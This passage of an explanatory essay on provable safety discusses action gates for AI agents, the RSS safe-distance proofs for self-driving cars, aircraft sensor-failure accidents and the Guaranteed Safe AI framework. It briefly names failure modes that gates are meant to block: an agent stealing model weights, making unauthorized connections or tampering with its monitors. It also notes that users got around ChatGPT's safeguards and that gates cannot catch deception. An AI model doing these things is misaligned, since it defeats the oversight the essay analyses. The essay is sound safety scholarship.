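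The same researchers define a perfect translation as one where the formal policy permits an action exactly when the ordinary-language policy does, in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the ordinary-language policy is ambiguous. An automatic check has to interpret that policy and could do so wrongly, so its result is at best probably right. Young's mathematical argument reaches a similar conclusion about specifying harm, but is less convincing.

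The researchers themselves propose more modest measures. Designers could define the important terms for each setting, for example by listing the websites the agent may trust. They could also restrict how people write policies, or try to limit how far the formal version can differ from the original. All of these are still open research problems.

Moon and Varshney reply that preventing many of the gravest failures doesn't require a definition of harm. They list unauthorized network connections, theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), irreversible payments, destruction of files, and tampering with the systems that monitor the AI. Each requires the agent to take a particular kind of action, which a narrow rule can forbid. For example, a rule can restrict an agent to three network addresses without defining what makes a connection harmful.

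This is a strong reply for agents whose main dangers come from a few powerful tools. An agent that can read one folder and has no network connection can't send the contents anywhere, whatever its intentions, as long as the gate and everything it runs on work. People already limit each other's power in a similar way, as when a bank gives a junior employee a spending limit without first defining dishonesty.

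The reply doesn't help when the harm is in the content of a permitted action. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee for this reason, and leave them to methods that work on the model itself. A gate can check who receives a message and whether it contains data from a confidential file, but not whether the message is a lie. For a chatbot that only answers questions, every answer is a permitted action, and nearly all the harm it could do comes from what its answers say.

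## The proved safe-distance rule for self-driving cars

Gates can also restrict physical machines. In one design for self-driving cars, an unverified system does the driving, and a simple controller takes over and brakes whenever a mathematical safety condition fails. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) takes this condition from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

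Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, based Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They summed up this duty in five rules: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see well, and prevent any crash you can prevent without causing another. They turned the rules into formulas and proved that no drivers collide if they all obey the rules.

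### How much room a car needs to stop

Suppose a self-driving car is following another car, and the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The gap the follower needs depends on six numbers:

- v, the follower's speed
- u, the leader's speed
- ρ, the follower's response time before it starts to brake
- a, the most the follower could accelerate during that time
- b, the least braking the follower then applies
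- B, the hardest the leader can brake.

In the worst case, the follower is speeding up when the leader brakes. It covers vρ + ½aρ² before it responds, and by then its speed is v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed s travels s²/(2b) before it stops, so the follower needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b). Meanwhile the leader moves forward by u²/(2B), which gives the follower that much extra room. The minimum gap is therefore

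d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Let both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², follower braking of 4 m/s² and leader braking of 8 m/s². The follower covers 31 metres before it brakes and 32²/8 = 128 metres while braking. The leader covers 30²/16 = 56.25 metres. The gap has to be

31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

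If the gap falls below d, the follower must start braking by the end of its response time and keep braking at rate b or more until the gap is safe again. The gap must pass through d before it reaches zero, and at d the follower still has just enough room to avoid a crash. Each dangerous episode therefore ends without a crash, and the same argument applies to every later episode, however long the journey.

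In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked this proof by computer, using a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Their invariant is that the point where the follower could stop is never beyond the point where the leader could.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the leader can brake harder than the follower. In that case, once the leader is slower it stays slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this assumption about braking crucial. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use it in their proof but leave it out when they state the result.

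Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula's minimum gap can be too short to prevent a crash when the follower has better brakes than the leader. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the follower gains 3 metres on the leader during the response time, and another 4.5 metres before it has slowed to the leader's speed. A follower that started 5 metres behind would hit the leader, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues published a corrected formula. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded their work.

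### Ice under one car

Now suppose that the follower keeps a gap of 102.75 metres, but ice reduces its braking to 2 m/s². It needs 32²/4 = 256 metres to stop after its response time, so the gap should have been

31 + 256 − 56.25 = 230.75 metres.

The follower has 128 metres too little room to stop, and hits the stationary leader at about 22.6 metres per second, or 51 mph. The theorem is still true, because it covers only followers that brake at 4 m/s² or more.

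If the leader were on the same ice and also braked at 2 m/s², it would take 225 metres to stop. The follower would then need a gap of only 62 metres, so 102.75 metres would be more than enough. The crash requires uneven ice. Koopman and colleagues describe a possible case in which the leader brakes in tyre tracks that earlier traffic has cleared of snow, while the follower, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

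Strauss and Mitsch generate monitors that compare the car's real motion with the model and report when the proof no longer applies. The monitors are useful for worn brakes, which they can detect during ordinary driving. On a patch of ice, a monitor could detect the weak braking only after the emergency had begun.

### Choosing the numbers

If engineers assumed the worst about every road, cars would have to leave enormous gaps. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gaps for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second with a half-second response time. The follower needs about 40 metres if both cars have good brakes and a good road, but 727 metres if it is on ice and the leader isn't. Other drivers wouldn't put up with a 727-metre gap on a warm summer day.

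The braking of the car in front raises the same difficulty, because the follower can't inspect its brakes. If the follower assumes that the car in front could stop instantly, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 159 metres. Even 102.75 metres is far more than people usually leave. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that drivers at this speed often keep much less than 45 metres. A response time of 0.3 seconds, which Hasuo uses in an example, would reduce the gap to about 70 metres.

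Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as a flat, dry highway or a hill with ice patches, and proving a safe distance for each. The car would switch between categories as conditions change, and might slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it hadn't detected any ice. The car would be much more useful on good roads, but the proof would then depend on it choosing the right category. A car that chose "dry" on an icy road would crash just as in the example.

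Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others. The professional association IEEE (2022) has since published a standard, IEEE 2846, which it amended in 2025. The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in such models. A companion guide from 2024 explains how to choose and check the values. According to IEEE's working group on behavioral safety, the standard excludes perception errors and "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios".

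### From two cars to a whole road

Analysing every car on a road together would take too much computation, so RSS applies its rules to pairs of cars. For each nearby car, the self-driving car calculates a limit on its own acceleration, then obeys the strictest one. If one car requires it to brake at 4 m/s² and another would let it accelerate, it brakes.

This works because the rules never conflict. If an extra rule required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between a fast follower and a braking leader would have to accelerate and brake at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their rules to avoid such contradictions, so that the proof for one pair of cars applies to all pairs.

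Cars also need a safe distance sideways, which has a similar formula. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so the required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the distance ahead, the car behind must brake. If it was the sideways distance, a car drifting towards the other must stop drifting. Further rules cover junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view. The final theorem, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia", is that no collisions occur if everybody follows all of the rules.

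### Fault instead of harm

A car surrounded by others on a highway can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. Mobileye's researchers therefore settled for a weaker specification, that the car never causes a crash. *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (Vision Systems Design, 2017) reported Intel's claim that a car in a "Safe State" cannot cause an accident, "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles".

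RSS defines a driver as responsible for a crash if the driver failed to respond as the rules require, so a car that always follows the rules is, by definition, never responsible. Mathematical proofs show that the rules never contradict each other, and that two cars that can see each other can't collide unless at least one breaks the rules. Hasuo considers this valuable for manufacturers, who currently can't tell how much liability they face. But the rules assume that a car can brake as hard as they require. The follower on ice can't, so under the rules it is responsible for the crash.

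When a crash involves a hidden object, it may not be clear who is responsible. Suppose the leader swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped car, which the follower then hits. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader broke the rules but was not in the collision.

The specification gap is most serious for pedestrians. A car with a green light may drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at a red one. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car isn't responsible under the specification. The car may also drive as if a child hidden behind a parked car won't run into its path, so it can kill a child who does run out without violating the specification.

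The rules require more than avoiding blame. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, a car must always be able to stop before it comes within about 50 centimetres of somebody standing in the road. A car must also try to avoid crashes that would be another driver's fault. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* requires a car to swerve into the next lane if an object suddenly appears in front of it, even if this breaks a traffic rule, as long as swerving wouldn't cause a different collision.

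Koopman and colleagues point out that assuming a child is behind every parked car would bring traffic to a halt. They suggest that cars use context, as people do. A child often follows a ball into the street, so a car that detects a rolling ball should slow right down.

### The debate over provably safe cars

The online essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* uses RSS to argue that proofs can be useful in the physical world. It proposes a car with a verified operating-system kernel, sensors of known reliability, and a gate that keeps a neural network within the RSS rules. One commenter doubted that a gate could be strict enough for a proof and still let the car drive well. The author replied that most of the rules only require the gate to limit the car's speed, which is easy to check.

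Another critic disputed the claim that, if all cars obeyed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". The critic pointed out that the road might be slippery, the car might misread the road's layout, or a pedestrian might do something the model excludes. The author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for lightning strikes and for pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. The critic was right that the theorem doesn't rule out accidents on real roads, even with perfect sensors.

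The author also argued that nobody can rule out harm without controlling everyone else on the road, and that people don't expect human drivers to rule it out. This is a good defence of fault as a standard for traffic, where the law has long defined what road users owe each other. The author accepts that some AI systems need a stricter standard. For example, an AI that explains how to make a bioweapon doesn't hurt anybody directly, but it helps somebody who might use one.

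The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected that safety "in an open world cannot be proved". Engineers can't guarantee that a perception system will recognise things it has never encountered, and companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport whose riders move unpredictably. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed that researchers measure progress by how far they can reduce the assumptions. The author agreed and added the words to the title.

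### A billion hours without a fatal mistake

The RSS formulas need correct positions and speeds. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects a stationary car 150 metres ahead. The moving car must start braking now at 3 m/s² if the stationary car is in its lane, but it can keep going if the stationary car is on the side of the road. A position error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, is enough for the system to mistake one situation for the other.

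Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one per million hours of driving. They expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer, so they aim for self-driving cars to be at fault in no more than one accident per billion hours, including accidents due to sensing errors.

Road tests can't realistically confirm such a rate. At an average of 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, or a year of driving for 3.3 million cars. A car with exactly this accident rate would still have a 37% chance of finishing that test without an accident. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, testers would need about 90 billion miles without an accident. They would also have to start again after every change to the software that plans the car's driving.

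Simulation doesn't solve the problem either. Even if a simulator predicted one version's accident rate perfectly, the next version might occasionally behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way nobody has modelled.

The RSS proof is meant to cover driving decisions, but not sensor errors. To reduce those, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separate sensing systems, based on different technologies such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). Each system classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the car follows the majority. A system can miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist (a "ghost"). Ghosts are dangerous because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

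Let p be the highest probability, per hour, that a single system makes either kind of mistake. If two systems are independent, the probability that both make the same kind of mistake is at most p². The paper allows for some dependence with a factor c, so that the probability is at most cp². The majority can be wrong only if at least two systems are. There are three pairs of systems and two kinds of mistake, so

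P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp².

With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, this comes to 0.6 per billion hours, which meets the target. Each system would then need roughly 100,000 hours of test data instead of a billion.

### Are the sensing systems independent?

The argument depends on c being close to 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give examples to support this but don't measure c. Radar works well in bad weather but has trouble with irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera is likely to miss a car in fog, while lidar is more likely to detect an object that isn't there. They add that a system affected by heavy fog would slow the car down, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do less damage.

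These examples make complete dependence unlikely, but even a small overlap matters, as it did for proof checkers. If p is 1 in 100,000 and, for 1% of each system's mistakes, another system makes the same mistake at the same time, c is 1,000 and the bound rises to 600 dangerous mistakes per billion hours. To meet the target, no more than about 1 in 60,000 of a system's mistakes can coincide with another's.

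The proposed tests couldn't detect an overlap that small. In 100,000 hours, each system would make about one mistake of each kind, which is too few to estimate how often mistakes coincide. If the systems were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours, so measuring the overlap directly would take more driving than the road test the argument was meant to replace. Engineers have to justify independence by studying how the sensors work, but systems whose sensors use different physics can still rely on the same faulty map or have the same gap in their training data.

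Using three systems is still worthwhile. Even with c at 1,000, the bound is about 33 times lower than for a single system, which could make either kind of mistake. But the bound is far above one in a billion.

Another approach is to prove a limit on the perception error. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes researchers who calculate how uncertain a neural network's output can be before the whole system becomes unsafe, then estimate how reliably the network stays within that limit. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the method on a drone that lands on an aircraft carrier. The guarantee is statistical, so it also depends on the test conditions resembling the real ones.

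### Recent studies and crash rates

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check when analysing simulated crashes. The study generates collisions and replays each one with a reference driver in place of the self-driving system. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the study attributes it to the self-driving system. The main reference driver brakes harder as the danger grows, which the researchers consider closer to human driving than a switch between "safe" and "unsafe".

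*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rules to cars that run some of their driving software on computers outside the vehicle. Any network delay adds to the response time. In the worked example, an extra half-second would raise the minimum gap from about 103 to 127 metres.

Neither study measures how often cars that follow RSS crash on real roads. Mobileye may soon have more data of its own, since it plans to launch a robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). A crash rate would include crashes caused by ice, sensor errors and other people's driving, most of which the proof excludes by assumption. The proof doesn't predict a crash rate, because it doesn't establish how often its assumptions hold.

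People also disagree about how much a good crash rate would justify. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents the objection that a company can't excuse deaths by pointing out that human drivers would have caused some anyway, just as a drug company can't skip clinical trial rules on the grounds that people would die of cancer during the trial. He finds both sides compelling and expects policymakers to struggle to choose between them.

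## Aircraft computers given wrong sensor readings

The safe-distance rule protects a car only if its sensors correctly measure the positions and speeds of other cars. Aircraft computers have depended on sensors in the same way for decades, and accident investigators publish the sensor readings and how the software responded. The systems in the following accidents used ordinary deterministic control software, not AI, and the software followed its rules each time.

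### Warsaw, 1993: when has an aircraft landed?

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. Besides its wheel brakes, an A320 has two other aids to stopping. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Either could cause a crash if it operated fully in flight, so the software locks both until the aircraft has landed. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the rules were:

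- The spoilers extend only if both main landing legs carry at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both legs are turning at more than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both legs carry that load.

Air traffic controllers had warned of sudden wind changes, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than usual, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also tilted the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind, and the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings were still holding up much of the aircraft's weight, and the left leg did not register a landing until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers unlocked only then. The wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, started about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

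The load sensors had correctly detected that the left leg was carrying too little weight. But no sensor can directly measure whether an aircraft has landed, so the designers used weight and wheel speed as a proxy. A proof could show that the spoilers never extend unless the proxy is true, and in Warsaw they didn't extend until it was. Safety also requires the proxy to be false whenever the aircraft is flying and to become true soon after it lands, but in Warsaw it became true too late.

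If weight on one landing gear leg had been enough, the spoilers could have risen 755 metres earlier. The aircraft might then have stopped in time, since the investigators estimated that it needed only about 310 metres more runway. But this looser condition would create a different danger, because the spoilers could also rise when an aircraft touches down on one wheel and bounces back into the air.

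The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause. The pilots landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, although the limit was 10. A cockpit display showed the wind, and they could still have abandoned the landing. The commission listed the aircraft's design as a further influence, along with the lack of guidance in the manual on how much extra runway a faster approach needs. The pilots had no way to override the lock, and the commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override. An override would help a crew who know they are on the ground, but it would also let a mistaken crew raise the spoilers in the air.

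### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers abruptly pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings.

The computers were responding to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so the computers lower the nose. The aircraft had three units that supplied this angle. For most other measurements, the computers used the median (the middle value) of three readings. They didn't use it for the angle of attack because one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong, making the median wrong too.

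The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated the accident. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the rule the computers used instead, which was roughly this:

1. Use the average of units 1 and 2.
2. If either of them strays too far from the median of all three, use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the next average of units 1 and 2 without this check.
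4. If a unit stays wrong for more than a second, ignore it for the rest of the flight.

A single brief spike was harmless because it had ended by step 3. But unit 1 sent a false spike and then another that was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the second spike was 50.6 degrees, so the computers calculated

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

and lowered the nose. Neither spike lasted long enough for step 4 to exclude the unit.

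For about two seconds, the captain pulled back on the control stick with no effect. The aircraft dropped 690 feet in 23 seconds and threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

The ATSB attributed the dives to the combination of the faulty unit and the limitation in the filtering rule. The unit had apparently attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but the investigators never found out what triggered this. Airbus redesigned the rule and removed the 1.2-second hold.

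Airbus had added the hold as part of a fix after a test flight in December 1991, when the two sensors on the right briefly gave wrong readings together and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. It analysed the new version and concluded that a false reading could force the nose down only if two units failed at once. It put the probability of that at less than one in a billion per flight hour. In fact one faulty unit was enough, though it forced the nose down only once in 28 million flight hours, which was within the certification limit for an accident of this severity.

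Formal verification might well have prevented this accident. The ATSB doubted that the automated safety tools of the time would have found the flaw, because they worked from known types of failure and nobody had listed spikes a particular time apart. A proof doesn't need such a list if it assumes the faulty unit can send any numbers. If engineers had tried to prove that one faulty unit can never move the calculated angle far from the truth, the proof would have failed at step 3, where the computers accept an unchecked value. The ATSB similarly thought that systematically checking every type of input, especially when the rule changes mode, would probably have exposed the problem.

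### The Boeing 737 MAX: one angle sensor

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a control function called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). If the angle of attack became too large, MCAS adjusted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

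Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, records that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from take-off, at one point showing 18 degrees when the right one showed −3. The aircraft was not close to stalling, but MCAS used the left sensor and pushed the nose down. The captain adjusted the tail to raise the nose, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

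This happened more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain's corrections usually lasted three to nine seconds. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter, and the nose dropped further each time. Near the end, the first officer was pulling back with 93 pounds of force while the aircraft descended at more than 10,000 feet per minute. All 189 people on board died.

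Another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. After MCAS pushed the nose down three times, their captain used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the tail, and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. He reported the conflicting speed and altitude readings to the engineers, but not that he had used the switches.

In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after its angle readings also went wrong shortly after take-off. The crash killed 157 people and led to the grounding of every 737 MAX, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

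The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. One, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was that Boeing designed MCAS to rely on a single angle sensor. AVweb's *Lion Air* adds that Boeing made wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and that maintenance staff failed to notice that the sensor was miscalibrated.

Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the disagreement before MCAS first moved the tail. Comparing two sensors can't identify the faulty one, but MCAS could have switched itself off, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A function the aircraft can't do without would need more than two sensors. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

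### Bad data, poor proxies and bad requirements

More accurate sensors would not have helped in Warsaw, since even a perfect load sensor would have reported too little weight on the left leg. The designers needed a better proxy for being on the ground or a safe way to override it. The Lion Air aircraft did have bad data, but sensors sometimes fail, and Boeing's more serious mistake was the requirement that let readings from one sensor push the nose down repeatedly. Qantas Flight 72 also had bad data, in one of the few patterns of false readings that its filtering rule did not handle.

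According to the ATSB, experts widely agree that when software contributes to an accident, the fault is usually in the requirements rather than the code. Proving that code meets a bad requirement doesn't fix the requirement, but engineers can check a detailed requirement against a more basic one. For example, "Hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds" conflicts with "one faulty unit must never cause a dive", even though it looks reasonable by itself.

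### Why the median of three works

A third sensor lets the computer outvote a faulty one. Suppose at most one of the three sensors is faulty. Let g and h be two good readings, with g ≤ h, and let f be the remaining reading, which could be any number.

- If f is less than g, the order is f, g, h, so the median is g.
- If f is between g and h, the median is f.
- If f is greater than h, the order is g, h, f, so the median is h.

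The median therefore always lies between the two good readings. If each good reading is within e of the true value t, both lie between t − e and t + e, and so does the median.

When a computer takes the median of three sensors, it makes no difference how wrong a single faulty one is. When the Qantas aircraft first dived, unit 1 read 50.6 degrees, unit 2 read 2.3 and unit 3 was working normally. The median would have been close to 2.3 degrees, while the average of units 1 and 2 was 26.

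### When sensors fail together

The proof covers one faulty sensor, so the next question is how often two fail. Suppose each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, and the failures are independent. With p as that chance,

P(two or more fail) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 in 100 million.

As with a self-driving car's sensing systems, though, failures can share a cause. Suppose ice, or a mistake by the workshop that calibrated all three sensors, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling them together. That adds 1,000 in 100 million, bringing the total to about 1,003. Three sensors are then only about ten times as reliable as one, instead of the more than 3,000 times they would be if they failed independently. Engineers would therefore gain more by separating the sensors than by making each one more reliable.

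Separating them can be difficult. The A330's designers had good aerodynamic reasons to expect its two right-hand sensors to give wrong readings at the same time, and both did so on the 1991 test flight.

Spare computers protect against one breaking down, but they can also all follow the same bad rule. Each of the A330's main flight computers had two channels that checked each other, and Airbus had separate teams write their software. But both teams worked from the same specification, and the other main computers were built to it too. After the first dive, the aircraft's monitoring system detected a discrepancy and transferred control to another computer, which followed the same rule and commanded the second dive.

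One defence is to compare different kinds of measurement. In level flight, the angle of attack is roughly the angle by which the nose points above the horizon. If the aircraft is flying level with its nose 2 degrees up, an angle of attack of 50 degrees can't be right. The ATSB lists such a comparison among the features that could have prevented the Qantas dives or made them less severe, but points out that extra checks add complexity and can introduce new errors.

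### Deliberately deceived sensors

As with proof checkers, failure rates that assume random faults don't apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker who can make one sensor give a false reading will usually try the same method on the others, and it will probably work if they are the same type. For example, three satellite-navigation receivers on one aircraft can all pick up the same false signal. The median of their positions is then also false, because more than one reading is wrong.

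An attacker can also choose a pattern that a filter handles badly. The Qantas pattern occurred by chance and caused a dive once in 28 million flight hours. An attacker who knew the old rule and controlled unit 1 could have sent two spikes 1.2 seconds apart at any time. Using the median of the three readings would have given this attacker much less control, because one false reading can move the median only within the gap between the two good ones. To move it further, the attacker would have to falsify a second sensor's reading, which is harder if the sensors work on different physical principles.

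Digital signatures offer another kind of protection because they can prove where a reading came from. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for safe AI calls for sensors whose readings come with a proof. To sign a reading, the sensor uses a secret key to compute a signature from the reading, its label and the time, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If nobody has stolen the secret key or broken the signature method, a valid signature shows that this sensor sent exactly this reading at the stated time.

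This would stop an attacker who alters readings on their way to the computer. It might also have exposed the mislabelled values on the Qantas flight, if each value had been signed together with its label before the unit mixed them up. But such checks take computing time. When the unit's manufacturer tested ways of comparing the values and labels sent with the expected ones, the comparisons interfered with the unit's fastest tasks.

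But a signature can't show that a reading is true. If somebody holds a lighter under a thermometer, the thermometer will sign the temperature of the flame. The Lion Air sensor would have signed its 18 degrees, and the insulin pump's faulty sensor its false reading. Cryptography can provide strong evidence that a sensor sent the number r, but a safety proof needs the true value to be within e of r. That depends on the sensor's calibration, its position and whether anyone has interfered with what it measures.

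## Guaranteed Safe AI and the British programme to build it

A safety proof needs a description of what a controller's actions will cause, as well as sensor data about the present. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors published in 2024, lists that description as one of three parts that every safety-critical AI system should have. Dalrymple was then leading a £59 million programme to build such systems at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. ARIA cancelled a central part of the programme in November 2025.

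### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For an AI that runs an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power stations, cables and customers respond to the AI's commands. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout on any day to one in a million. The verifier would produce evidence, ideally a proof that anyone can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

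Proofs about neural networks often need no world model, because they concern only what the network outputs for given inputs. Researchers proved many such properties of the ACAS Xu networks, yet following the networks' advice could still end in a collision. Dalrymple and his co-authors want proofs about outcomes, such as whether anybody gets hurt.

They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. AI developers still rely mainly on tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

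The paper ranks the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, regardless of how difficult they are.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
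| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few manageable properties | Randomly varied tests |
| 4 | Models proved to agree with the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the proof covers every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | Automated search that also examines the system's internal states |
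| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Tests that would cover every input if they ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Tests with full eventual coverage that try likely failures early |
| 8 | – | – | Tests with a known limit on what they have missed so far |
| 9 | – | – | Proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Proof short enough for people to read and check |

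A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but a good verifier can't make up for a bad world model. If the world model is a black-box simulator, even a flawless proof only establishes how the AI behaves in the simulator.

The top level for world models suits some narrow tasks, such as running a DNA synthesizer that only has to avoid making sequences on a forbidden list. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice is at the other extreme, because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

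### Why the paper speaks of limits on probability

The joint paper mostly aims for upper limits on the probability of harm, though two of its co-authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, have argued elsewhere that some harms can be made physically impossible. For example, no controller can guarantee that a power grid will never fail, because a storm could bring down the lines, but a proof might establish an upper limit on how often it fails. Society could then choose how many accidents of each size to accept per year.

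Some uncertainties, which economists call Knightian, have no agreed probability. Engineers can estimate from records how often turbines break down, but records are little help in estimating the chance that somebody will sabotage the grid next year. The paper proposes handling such uncertainty with a conservative model, which includes everything the real system might do, even if it also includes things the system would never do. A proof that covers every behaviour in the model therefore covers the real system.

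### For every plausible starting condition

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the guarantee that ARIA's programme was meant to deliver. Let C be a starting condition, such as the state of a grid at midnight, and let I be the set of all plausible ones. A trajectory is the whole course of events that follows. The guarantee is

for every C in I, P(unsafe trajectory | C) ≤ p,

where p is a limit that people have chosen.

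This guarantee is stricter than a limit on the average failure rate. Suppose a controller causes a blackout whenever the day begins with three particular power stations out of service, and never otherwise. Such days occur once in 3,000 years, so its average failure rate is below one in a million per day. But it doesn't meet the guarantee, because it is certain to fail from that starting condition. The engineers could leave the condition out of I by calling it implausible, so somebody has to check what they excluded.

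Dalrymple also gives a sample specification, which allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Comparing the AI with inaction makes sense for a household robot, but a power grid would soon fail if nobody controlled it. A careless controller could cause blackouts and still meet the specification, because the same people would have lost power anyway. It would be better to compare the AI with the people who run the grid today.

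### A proof for a small grid

An imaginary island has a power grid with a backup battery. Every 15 minutes, the battery gains one unit of charge if there is spare power and loses one if there is a shortage. The island has a blackout if the battery runs out. The battery starts the day with 10 units and is too large to fill up that day.

Engineers have three candidate models of the island. With the AI in control, the chance of a shortage in any 15-minute period is 10% in one model, 15% in another and 20% in the third. To prove a limit on the chance of a blackout, give each charge level c a danger score

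V(c) = (1/4)ᶜ.

The score is 1 when the battery is empty and a quarter as large for each extra unit of charge. If the chance of a shortage is q, the average score after one period is

(1 − q) × V(c)/4 + q × 4V(c) = (0.25 + 3.75q) × V(c).

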